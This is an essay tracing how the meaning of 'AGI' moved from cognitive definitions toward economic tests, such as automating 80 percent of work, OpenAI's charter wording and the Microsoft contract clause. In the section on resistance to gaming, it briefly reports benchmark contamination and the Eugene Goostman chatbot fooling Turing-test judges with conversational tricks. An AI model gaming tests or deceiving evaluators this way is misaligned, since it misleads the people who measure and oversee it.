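# How the meaning of "AGI" moved from general intelligence toward economic tests such as doing 80 percent of human work

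## What AGI meant before 2023

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a disputed term for artificial intelligence whose abilities are about as broad as a human's. People who use the term mostly agree that an AGI would do many things, including some its builders never prepared it for, whereas most AI programs to date have done only one. They agree much less on how to recognize an AGI. Cognitive definitions are based on mental abilities, such as reasoning, memory and learning new skills, while economic definitions are based on the paid work a machine can do or the money it can earn. One recent economic proposal sets the threshold at 80 percent of human work.

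AI that does one kind of task is called narrow AI. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives two examples from IBM. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, but it could not apply that skill to any other problem until programmers had substantially rewritten it. Watson beat two all-time champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, but moving it to insurance or call-center support would have meant more reprogramming. Adams and colleagues compared this to performing brain surgery on a person every time a new sort of task came up.

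Generality, the range of tasks that a single system can do or learn to do, is more than a collection of skills. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, illustrates this with an imaginary "Kludge AI" made by combining the best narrow programs. The Kludge AI is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most, which is also roughly true of any particular person. But it lacks general intelligence because it cannot necessarily take on a more or less arbitrary new problem or apply what it learned in one domain to another.

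Discussing work requires two more distinctions, between tasks and jobs and between capability and deployment. A task is one piece of work, such as checking a contract for errors. A job is the bundle of tasks an employer pays one worker to do, and a machine that does nine tenths of them may still not replace the worker. Capability is what a system could do if someone used it, while deployment is what people actually use it for. A firm may leave a capable machine idle because people are cheaper, because the law requires a human signature, or because the firm has not yet reorganized its office.

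### The term and its cognitive meaning

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud feared that AGI and molecular manufacturing would let rival states build weapons so fast that each would feel pressure to strike first. Then at the University of Maryland, he wrote the paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology rather than one on AI.

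Gubrud's definition required systems to match or exceed the human brain "in complexity and speed", to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and to be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. He emphasized the last condition. The machines did not have to be conscious, he wrote, or have any competence that their application did not require. What mattered was that they could replace human brains in running a mine or a factory, flying an airplane, or planning a battle. The first definition on record therefore already tied AGI to work as well as cognition, before business took up the idea.

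Gubrud's term did not catch on, and other people invented it again a few years later. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he recalls that the chosen suggestion came from Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Peter Voss, an entrepreneur in the same circle, gave a slightly different account in an interview with Intel, saying that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the name together. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

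Goertzel liked that the reinvented name, "AGI", echoed the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The obvious alternative, "strong AI", already had a different meaning in philosophy, where it concerned whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. He conceded that "general" was also an awkward word, since no real system will ever be totally general, only more general than others.

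In 2007, Legg and Marcus Hutter gave that idea a mathematical form, defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They defined an agent as anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is whatever responds to those actions, such as a chess opponent, a maze, or a market. It returns new observations and a number, called the reward, that represents how well the agent is meeting its goal.

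The score is a weighted sum of the average reward the agent would collect in each environment that a computer program could generate. Simpler environments count more, and each extra bit in the length of the shortest program that generates an environment halves its weight. A chess program gets a low score because it does very well in one environment and about as well as chance in the rest. An agent that can learn scores higher because learning earns it some reward in almost every environment.

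Nobody can calculate this definition's score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an arbitrary environment. Legg and Hutter had therefore supplied an ideal and left the practical test to others. The score also ranks agents as more or less intelligent without marking a point at which one becomes an AGI, and its definition makes no reference to humans. Anyone who wanted to say "we are 40 percent of the way to AGI" needed a different measure, and human work was an obvious choice.

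### Human work as the yardstick

In the early years of AI, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite the line from Simon (1965), *The shape of automation for men and management*, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960 and explains its context. Simon was distinguishing what machines could technologically do from what it would be economical to have them do. He expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, where the machine's lead over them was smallest. These were some manual work in rough surroundings, operating earth-moving equipment, and services that depend on meeting face to face.

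Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have had human-level AI in mind. But the surviving earth-movers do not show that Simon's machines fell short of human ability, because comparative advantage leaves people with jobs even when machines are better at everything. The passage does show that Simon's prediction already distinguished between what machines can do and where they are used. Other pioneers also described future machines sometimes by their intellect and sometimes by their effect on work. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that once machines could design better machines, people would no longer have to work. By 1965, as Muehlhauser documents, he was defining an "ultraintelligent machine" entirely by its superiority in "intellectual activities".

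The twenty years passed without such machines. During the 1970s most of the field turned to expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to one narrow problem, and some made real money. One called R1 had almost no generality. It configured customers' orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, yet by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes.

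Nils Nilsson, another of the field's early leaders, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984), written during the expert-systems boom, that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil and that people ought to welcome this. His 2005 article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine passes if judges cannot tell its conversation from a person's, with what he called the employment test. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that humans ordinarily do. Progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably, so a threshold of 80 percent of human work is a point on Nilsson's scale.

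The extract in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* includes Nilsson's sample of 22 jobs from America's Job Bank, a public list. The list had more than 1,500 jobs when Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, showed the same sample to students. The sample includes computer programmer, paralegal, financial examiner, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and marriage counselor. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that doing all these jobs was far too hard a test, and in reply he asked what they thought "human-level" meant, given that humans do all of them.

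Nilsson changed the test to require only that machines have the capability to automate a job, whether or not anybody had done so. If machines actually had to hold the jobs, the result would depend on wages, laws and habits, and many of the jobs would disappear anyway, as making buggy whips had. MIRI adopted this change and suggested listing economically important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each, and having the machine take them all. MIRI admitted that this was a bit unfair, since probably no single human could pass them all, but a machine with general intelligence ought to be able to train itself for each exam far faster than a person could.

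Nilsson claimed that real human-level AI would make it possible to automate "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". The converse does not follow, because a thousand special-purpose machines might do a thousand jobs without any of them being general. Nilsson seems to have seen this gap in the employment test. He therefore opposed working toward automation with special-purpose systems and argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. He treated the share of jobs automated as a measure of generality, but that share alone does not show whether the systems can learn new jobs.

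The researchers who had adopted the term AGI saw no conflict between this measure and their own cognitive aims. Adams and colleagues, including Goertzel, built on a 2009 workshop that tried to draw up a roadmap for the field. They judged human intelligence too varied for anyone to construct a comprehensive and fine-grained measure of AGI, so they took Nilsson's goal as the best high-level aim they could agree on. Their roadmap followed the stages of child development and ended at human performance across "the full breadth of cognitive and intellectual abilities". MIRI took a similar approach a year after their paper, explaining AGI as the capacity to pursue goals efficiently across many domains, comparing four practical tests for it, and leaning toward Nilsson's.

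### The 2018 charter

OpenAI published the best-known economic definition of AGI in its April 2018 charter. It stated its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

This charter definition is stricter than Nilsson's test in that machines must outperform people, where Nilsson required only acceptable work, and must do so with a high degree of autonomy. It is looser in that it has no list of jobs. "Most" presumably means more than half, but the charter doesn't specify whether that is half of all jobs, tasks, hours or wages. The plural "systems" could include a collection of specialized machines, and the definition drops the requirement that a system be able to learn new work.

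Probably no one at OpenAI weighed each word so closely. The following year, when the company announced a new legal structure to raise more capital, *The OpenAI Mission*, by two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, repeated the definition with "automated systems" in place of "highly autonomous systems". They did not comment on the change, although it alters the meaning, since a program can automate a process with very little autonomy. Reporters did not treat the wording as a break with the older idea either. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines with real intelligence* (2018) quoted the phrase about economically valuable work and explained in the next sentence that OpenAI wanted machines smarter than people.

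### How physical work dropped out

On a plain reading, the charter definition covers physical work such as roofing and dishwashing, as Nilsson's test did. Gubrud had mines and factories in mind. Goertzel promoted a "coffee test", in which a robot enters an ordinary American house and works out how to make coffee. But by the early 2020s many people discussing AGI pictured a system that works at a computer, and a number of definitions came to specify "cognitive" tasks or work that a person could do remotely.

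The main reason was that robots lagged. Simon had guessed in 1960 that work in rough physical surroundings would be automated last, and in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than match one-year-olds at perceiving and moving about. Even so, MIRI in 2013 ranked the coffee test as probably easier than earning a university degree. By the end of 2022 language models could write a passable student essay, but working in a stranger's kitchen was still very hard for a robot. OpenAI had closed its robotics team in 2021. Not everyone dropped physical work from AGI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built his account of it around two imagined agents "that do real work", one of which was a robot caring for an elderly person at home.

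Leaving out physical work can be justified in principle, since a person who loses the use of their hands does not become less intelligent, but it also makes the target much easier to hit. At least eight of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample are mainly manual. A machine that could do 11 of the other 14 would score 50 percent on his full list and 79 percent with those eight jobs removed.

Economic definitions of AGI are decades older than 2023. Before OpenAI's charter, they came mostly from researchers who wanted a practical way to measure something they still thought of as intelligence. Since then, the people using these definitions and their reasons for using them have changed.

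## How economic definitions spread from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's next widely publicized definition of AGI was cognitive. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT made the company famous, its chief executive, Sam Altman, published an essay called "Planning for AGI and Beyond". A chronology in the newsletter enlightenedspectator sets the essay beside OpenAI's charter. Altman restated the company's mission, but this time he explained AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work.

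OpenAI also kept its charter, so since 2023 it has had two definitions, and a system could meet either one without the other. A system that reasoned better than nearly everyone might count as generally smarter than humans, but if it lost track of any task longer than an hour, it would fail the charter definition, which requires a high degree of autonomy. A thousand narrow programs that together did most paid work better than people would meet the charter definition without being generally smarter than humans. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, still gave both wordings when it covered OpenAI's claims about AGI in September 2026.

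In July 2024 OpenAI introduced a five-level scale of AI progress. The levels are chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems at a human level, agents that take actions, "innovators" that help with invention, and AI that can do the work of a whole organization. The lower levels mostly describe abilities, while the top one describes work. None is called AGI, and Goldman (2024) asked where AGI had gone in the headline of *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. The profit threshold became public at the end of that year. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the figure of about $100 billion appeared alongside wording close to the charter's.

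### Marcus's account of the change

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made the best-known case that economic definitions pushed aside an older and clearer meaning. *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, which he wrote around the start of 2025, defines AGI as a flexible and general intelligence whose "resourcefulness and reliability" at least match a human's. Marcus had checked this definition with Goertzel and Legg, who approved it, and Voss did not object. He considers OpenAI's phrase of February 2023 reasonably consistent with it, but complains of "a lot of mission creep ever since".

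OpenAI's charter definition, Marcus's first example of mission creep, dates from April 2018, almost five years before the phrase it supposedly replaced. Going by these dates, OpenAI moved from an economic wording to a cognitive one. The older meaning was also less settled than Marcus suggests. Goertzel, whose approval he cites, was one of the researchers who in 2012 took Nilsson's employment test as the best high-level goal for the field.

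Marcus is on firmer ground when he says that his own goalposts have not moved. In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, described AGI as AI with "the power and flexibility of human intelligence", which is nearly the same idea. (Marcus's later post places his bet with Musk around May 2023, about a year too late.)

Two other moves on Marcus's list have little to do with economics. One is to announce that AGI has already arrived, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig did in October 2023, arguing that the leading language models were competent at a very wide range of tasks. The other is to write at length about AGI's consequences without defining it, which Marcus says Altman has done. His post is better evidence that people were using the term loosely than that they were all moving toward definitions based on work and money.

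### Where the 80 percent threshold came from

The 80 percent definition of AGI traces back to one sentence in the same post. Marcus wrote that OpenAI had at one point suggested defining AGI as a system that could do 80 percent of economically valuable human work, "perhaps based on a suggestion from Vinod Khosla", adding "if I recall correctly". Khosla was the first venture capitalist to back OpenAI, in 2019.

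No published statement by OpenAI or Khosla that defines AGI this way has turned up. OpenAI may have used the figure in a talk or meeting that nobody wrote up. Khosla has, however, repeatedly published a forecast that uses the same figure.

In March 2023 Vinod Khosla said that in 25 years AI would be capable of doing 80 percent of all jobs, in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Vinod Khosla on how AI will ‘free humanity’*. When the journalist Kara Swisher put that figure to him a few months later on her podcast, On with Kara Swisher, he replied that he had said 80 percent of 80 percent of all jobs, which is 64 percent. Khosla Ventures' 2024 essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* kept the 25-year horizon and explained the figure as 80 percent of the work in 80 percent of jobs. The essay does not define AGI, but it does distinguish capability from deployment, since Khosla expected some societies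 to forbid AI from doing jobs that it could do.

*Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla predicts AI will replace 80% of jobs* (Lutz, 2025) reported that by July 2025 Khosla was saying AI would be able to do 80 percent of any economically valuable job within five years. This was still a forecast in March 2026, when the headline of Fortune's *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%* (2026) gave the date as 2030. In three years the forecast date had moved from about 2048 to 2030, while the figure stayed at 80 percent.

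Khosla's view of AGI is further evidence that the 80 percent mark is not his definition of it. In April 2025 his firm posted an interview, Khosla and Agarwal (2025), *Why I Backed OpenAI, AGI, & the Zero to One Team*, with a description that mentions "his belief that AGI is already here". Three months later he said the 80 percent mark was up to five years away, which would contradict that belief if he defined AGI by that mark.

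Khosla Ventures' *Agentic AI Summit*, a summary of a public conversation, probably presents a forecast as a present fact. It reports Khosla as saying that AI "already performs 80% of valuable jobs". If he believed that, the two milestones would coincide. But the claim contradicts the forecast that Fortune reported in 2026, and the same sentence of the summary contains a prediction about 2030. The summary of the April interview is just as short and deserves some caution for the same reason.

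The threshold most likely arose because Marcus remembered Khosla's number together with the charter's phrase about economically valuable work. They are easy to combine because the charter doesn't specify how much "most" is. The resulting definition is clear enough to examine and resembles definitions that other people hold, but the only basis for attributing it to OpenAI is Marcus's hedged memory.

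### From percentages to a billion-dollar company

In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defined AGI by the share of human work it could do, using two figures, 98 percent of jobs and 95 percent of white-collar work. The second leaves out the physical jobs that robots still do poorly, which continues the narrowing that began before 2023. Patel did not treat work as the only possible measure. That August he joined the economist Noah Smith for a discussion, hosted by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that contrasted economic definitions with cognitive and "godlike" ones (Torenberg, Smith and Patel 2025, *Dwarkesh and Noah Smith on AGI and the Economy*).

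Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Several people disagreed, including Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. In her reply, she quoted the definition in OpenAI's charter and then Wikipedia's, under which AGI would match or surpass humans "across virtually all cognitive tasks". She described the two as similar, although the first is economic and the second cognitive, and evidently thought they described roughly the same machine.

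In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used a different economic test on Lex Fridman's podcast. He accepted the ability to create a company worth $1 billion as the mark of AGI and said that AGI was already here, though he did not think an AI could run Nvidia. According to TechSpot (2026), he pointed to the success of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, and imagined agents designing online influencers or running digital communities by themselves.

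This test requires a much narrower range of abilities than any test based on a percentage of jobs. A single popular app would satisfy it, even if the system that made the app were useless at accounting or nursing. AI had not visibly passed this test either. Gil Luria, a technology analyst interviewed in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), thought such a company was possible in theory, but called it "a hypothetical" until someone could point to one built by a lone person with an AI model or by an agent alone.

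### The declarations of September 2026

By late summer, Altman and Huang were both playing down the term. Altman told the Sources podcast that AGI was a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reported. He thought it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", but said announcing its arrival would have no significance. He added that people at OpenAI talked more about a continuous rise toward superintelligence. On an earnings call, Huang called the milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks.

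On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, company president Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and he ended the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." He left it to users to decide whether Astra itself qualified, though he thought people might look back on it as the model that did.

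Three days later Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived with Astra. He credited the 100,000 Nvidia chips used in training, though an earlier version of the post, since deleted, had said 300,000. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, and TechSpot wrote that both of his declarations that year sounded like attempts to sell more chips.

Neither Huang nor Brockman appears to have relied on an economic definition. Huang, as Roytburg noticed, did not mention the billion-dollar company he had talked about in March. Brockman did emphasize that Astra could control a computer to do office tasks, such as working through spreadsheets and online forms, often faster than any human. But the score he publicized came from ARC-AGI-3, a cognitive test that measures how efficiently a system adapts to new problems. The foundation that runs the test saw meaningful progress in the result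 but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". In the remarks that Fried and Information Age quote, Brockman did not argue that Astra outperformed people at most economically valuable work.

The objections were also largely about cognitive ability. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities, and expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do but Astra could not. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticized both of OpenAI's definitions. She said that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that "generally smarter than humans" does not specify which humans, at what tasks, or with what tools. She concluded that no definition was stable enough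 to decide the matter either way.

### Whether the meaning changed

People who say the meaning of AGI has drifted could be claiming that an economic meaning has replaced the cognitive one, that the number of meanings has grown, or that new people with their own concerns have started using the word.

If economic definitions had replaced cognitive ones, some of the people and organizations on record at more than one date should have switched from a cognitive definition to an economic one. There is little sign of this. Marcus held the same view in 2022 and 2025. Huang adopted an economic test in March 2026 and apparently dropped it by September. Altman went from defining AGI to dismissing the term. OpenAI comes closest to a switch, because its reported contract with Microsoft added a profit figure some time after the company began describing systems "smarter than humans". But the contract attached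 that figure to essentially the same wording OpenAI had published in 2018.

Cognitive definitions also kept appearing. *Levels of AGI*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in November 2023, ranks systems by how well they perform a range of non-physical tasks compared with people of different skill levels. In a short survey of the term, METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, describes AGI as matching or exceeding humans across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. It lists Gubrud's 1997 definition, the one in OpenAI's charter and DeepMind's, in that order, as examples of how the wording varies. The first two refer to work and the third does not, which is the reverse of the usual account, in which definitions moved from general intelligence toward work.

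There is much better evidence that definitions of AGI multiplied. *Do we already have AGI?*, a 2026 essay by the writer Benjamin Todd, sorts the definitions in circulation into several main types and puts the economic ones third. OpenAI alone has defined AGI in a charter, a slogan, a five-level scale and a contract. Some newer definitions also combine general intelligence with economic tests. OpenAI's scale, for example, starts with conversation and ends with doing the work of an organization.

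Much of the spread of economic definitions came from new people discussing AGI. Before 2023, the people defining the term were mostly researchers, some of whom had worked on it for twenty years. Those quoted since then include a venture capitalist, the head of a chip company, a podcaster and many business reporters. Most of them had never published a cognitive definition, so they had none to abandon. An investor who asks how AI will affect the labor market is asking a different question from Legg and Hutter, who asked how to define intelligence.

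These statements show that both kinds of definition were available throughout, but not how often each came up. People who learned about AGI from the business press after 2023 probably saw the economic wording first and most often, and for them AGI did come to mean something about jobs. The emphasis shifted in that limited sense, but hardly anyone who already had a definition replaced it.

### Why economic tests gained ground

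Critics' first explanation for the shift is commercial incentive. Walsh agreed with Altman that AGI was a marketing term, but told Information Age that it was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needed to "achieve" it to keep raising money. OpenAI was then worth more than $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

This is a plausible motive for announcing AGI, but a weaker one for defining it economically. OpenAI wrote its charter in 2018, when it was still a nonprofit and had almost nothing to sell. A company eager to announce AGI would benefit more from a vague definition than from one outsiders could check against employment figures. Brockman made his announcement without citing the charter's wording. The best counterexample is Huang, who accepted the billion-dollar company test and declared it passed in the same conversation.

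It is also unclear whether the announcements benefited the companies financially. Roytburg reports that Nvidia's shares fell 2 percent on the first day of trading after Huang's September post. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15 percent, but Luria attributed such gains to the quality of the new model. Commerce probably influenced the choice of definition in a more ordinary way, because companies were now selling AI to employers, who wanted to know what work it would do.

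The need for something measurable better explains why work appealed to people as a yardstick. Johnson's questions about "smarter" are hard to answer, whereas a task that someone already pays for has a customer and a standard of acceptable quality. OpenAI says its own testing moved in this direction, from exam-style questions in dozens of subjects to fixing bugs in real software, then to freelance programming jobs with real payouts, and then to GDPval, a set of tasks taken from the work of experienced professionals in many occupations.

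But the need for measurable definitions also produced more exact cognitive tests. Todd describes one that scores AI on ten mental abilities, with 100 percent as the human level. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Marcus agreed on ten tasks with Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, and the two bet on whether AI would manage at least eight by the end of 2027. Measurability therefore explains why both kinds of definition became more detailed, but not a preference for economic ones.

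The timing best fits the last explanation, that AI systems were passing the older tests. By the end of 2022 a language model could hold a conversation, and exam questions soon stopped separating strong models from weak ones. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concluded in 2023 that such models were already AGI. Most people did not, and those who disagreed had to say what was missing. "It still can't do my job" was an easy answer, and plainly true. No one has shown that this is how the economic definitions spread, but it would explain why they became popular just as chatbots became good, after the charter had attracted much less attention for almost five years.

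### Whether the bar rose or fell

If definitions changed mainly because models had passed older tests, the economic definitions should have been harder to meet than those tests, and they were. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig took the view that a model able to discuss bookkeeping and enough other subjects competently was already AGI, whereas the charter definition requires a system to do the bookkeeping better than a bookkeeper. Khosla's statements imply the same ordering, because he apparently thought that by 2025 AGI had arrived but AI able to do 80 percent of jobs had not.

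The 80 percent definition is easier to meet than Marcus's, and he calls it a "retrenchment". It allows AI to fail at a fifth of the work and leaves out every ability that nobody pays for. A collection of separate systems could also satisfy it.

Cognitive definitions have also changed in difficulty. They became easier to meet when they dropped physical work, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. More recently, some have become harder. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves "full AGI" for systems that can do, without help, every cognitive task that even the most capable people can do. The tasks in the bet between Marcus and Brundage include writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which very few people have done.

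The share of work required by economic definitions rose from "most" in the 2018 charter to the 80 percent that Marcus remembered, and then to Patel's 95 and 98 percent. Part of that rise reflects a narrower scope, because Patel's 95 percent covers only white-collar work. Huang's test was less demanding, requiring one successful company instead of a share of all jobs.

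## The case for an economic test, and the contract that used one

Some people define AGI by work because they doubt that general intelligence exists. In October 2025, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, compared the idea to phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed escaped from burning things. Researchers used to think that humans had one general ability that a machine would have to copy, but scientists now break intelligence down into capabilities that occur in different combinations. Vallor took this as a reason to give up on AGI. The science blogger 4gravitons agrees with much of her argument in a reply, *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, but keeps AGI as the name of a product.

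### AGI as a product

The blogger argues that AGI researchers must be after heuristics, the quick and fallible methods people use when they have no reliable procedure, since computers already have memory, speed and the ability to run any algorithm. No heuristic works well on every problem, so perfectly general intelligence makes little sense as a scientific goal.

On this view, AGI is no more a scientific category than the word processor is. Handling words takes many capabilities, some of which typewriters already had and some of which still require human writers. Yet people know what a word processor is, and it transformed secretarial work without doing everything a secretary did in the 1960s. AGI would similarly be a machine that does a much broader set of tasks well enough for people to use it instead of hiring someone.

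An economic test identifies a recognizable product only if the same technology can do many tasks. If machines took over bookkeeping in one decade and translation in another, by unrelated methods, nobody would need a single name for them. The blogger thinks it is reasonable to expect a "package deal", because a decent number of intellectual tasks seem to come bundled. Language models provide some support for this, since the training that taught them to write also let them translate, summarize and program. But the bundling needs an explanation, and it resembles the pattern in people's test scores that led psychologists to infer the g factor. A believer in general intelligence could therefore reply that this bundling is what they mean by the term.

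The computer scientist Julian Togelius (2025) suggests a more exact version, in which an AGI could do a large majority of economically important tasks, say 90 percent, excluding those that involve handling physical objects. It would need only a short prompt or a single example, and it would match an average human professional on quality, speed and cost. The cost condition excludes a system that writes a good contract but uses $10,000 of computing. The limit on instruction restores some of what the charter definition had dropped, because picking up a task from one example is close to learning a job.

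Togelius offered this as the most defensible definition he could think of that was "relevant to actual human concerns", though he had doubts about it. Four months earlier, in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, Togelius (2024) had objected that work becomes less valuable once machines do it, and that people then find other work, as they did when they left farming.

### Effects that people notice

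Togelius's phrase about human concerns points to a second argument, that an economic test measures what most people want to know. A government planning unemployment insurance needs an estimate of how much paid work machines could take over. A score for reasoning or memory would not provide that estimate until someone worked out which jobs depend on those abilities.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took this argument further than most. According to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, he dismissed claims to have reached AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said in 2025 that the real test would be the world economy growing at 10 percent. That tests deployment, so a capable system could fail it for years while firms reorganized. A 2026 book, excerpted in Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, focuses on capability instead. It proposes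 replacing the term AGI with "Obsoleting Machine", meaning a machine that produces labor, because it considers AGI too focused on thinking like a human.

AI might affect more than work. A system that could shut down power grids would alarm a government even if the system could do few jobs. The argument from effects therefore supports an economic test for questions about wages and employment more strongly than it supports one as a general warning sign.

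### Resistance to gaming

Economic tests may also be harder to cheat on than puzzles and exams. Some of the evidence that tests get gamed comes from opponents of economic definitions. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* in reply to a 2026 essay in *Nature* which argued that AI had already reached the human level. They complain that developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves, or on artificial data that closely resembles them. They also cite Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test by playing conversational tricks on gullible judges.

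Quattrociocchi and colleagues then use economic evidence to show the gap between scores and real ability. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms were seeing meaningful returns. The studies they rely on date from 2023 to 2025 and provide little evidence about the models of late 2026. Marcus's use of this kind of evidence is striking because in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?* he calls definitions based on profits or jobs "fundamentally misguided". The two views are consistent, since weak economic results can be a reason to doubt that a machine is intelligent even if strong ones would not prove that it is.

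Paid work is hard to game because it has no answer key to memorize. A bookkeeping program must handle thousands of customers whose records are messy in different ways, and if it makes mistakes, the tax office will contact some of those customers. This protection weakens when a tester replaces real customers with a fixed sample of tasks, because developers can train for the sample. Financial results have a different weakness, because a company has considerable freedom in choosing which costs to set against which revenue.

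### Whether the test values the wrong things

Rebecca Johnson, the Sydney researcher who criticized both of OpenAI's definitions, objects to the words "economically valuable" on both practical and moral grounds. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages and institutions, and that the phrase favors productivity over ethical judgment, care, responsibility and democratic reasoning. She also asked why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence.

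Defenders can reply that measuring an effect does not require judging what matters most. Officials who count the jobs lost in a flood are not claiming that jobs were the most precious thing in the town. An economic test describes the labor market accurately when it counts a paid aide's work but not the same work done by a woman looking after her elderly father, because only the aide could lose wages to a machine.

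The reply still leaves the test dependent on institutions. If the test weights work by pay, replacing a thousand lawyers counts for more than replacing a thousand care workers, and a pay rise for care workers would change a machine's score even if the machine stayed the same. The reply also leaves Johnson's last question unanswered, since a test of effects on paid work is not meant to detect general intelligence. The 4gravitons blogger could happily accept this, but OpenAI would find it harder because it has also used "AGI" for systems "generally smarter than humans".

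### The 2019 contract

For almost seven years the meaning of AGI also had legal consequences, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could license. OpenAI announced the deal in July 2019. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it needed a lot of money for computing but did not want to change its focus by building a product. It would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

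The contract became public only as an exhibit in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract repeats the charter definition almost word for word. One difference is that the contract refers to "a highly autonomous system", while the charter uses the plural. Read literally, the singular would exclude a collection of specialized programs, which the plural allows, although contracts often provide that the singular includes the plural.

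Each side got something it wanted and seemed to give up little in return. OpenAI received $1 billion and access to Microsoft's computers without handing over AGI, the technology its mission was about. Microsoft received a commercial license and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The technology news site The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the AGI provision because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

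Microsoft was also relaxed about the deal's other limit, a cap on what investors in OpenAI's new for-profit company could earn, with the rest going to the nonprofit. In an email that GeekWire found among the court filings, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and therefore not "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to earn far more from selling cloud computing.

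### Why contracts need a checkable trigger

Microsoft invested up to $2 billion more in 2021 and another $10 billion in 2023. By then the AGI provision was a serious risk for Microsoft, because OpenAI's board could cut off its access by deciding that AGI had been achieved.

The charter's wording was a poor way to settle such a decision. Reuters, drawing partly on a 2023 paper by Google researchers, asked what "most" meant and whether anyone could measure it before the systems were in use, especially if laws or ethical worries slowed their adoption. A mission statement can leave these questions open, but in a contract each gives the losing side grounds to sue.

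Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay investors to take on the risk of rare disasters. Vague terms in early bonds led to disputes, including a five-year legal fight over what one bond covered after a 2008 hurricane. Newer bonds often use a trigger that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a named location. Drug companies do something similar when they make part of a purchase price depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a treatment by a certain date.

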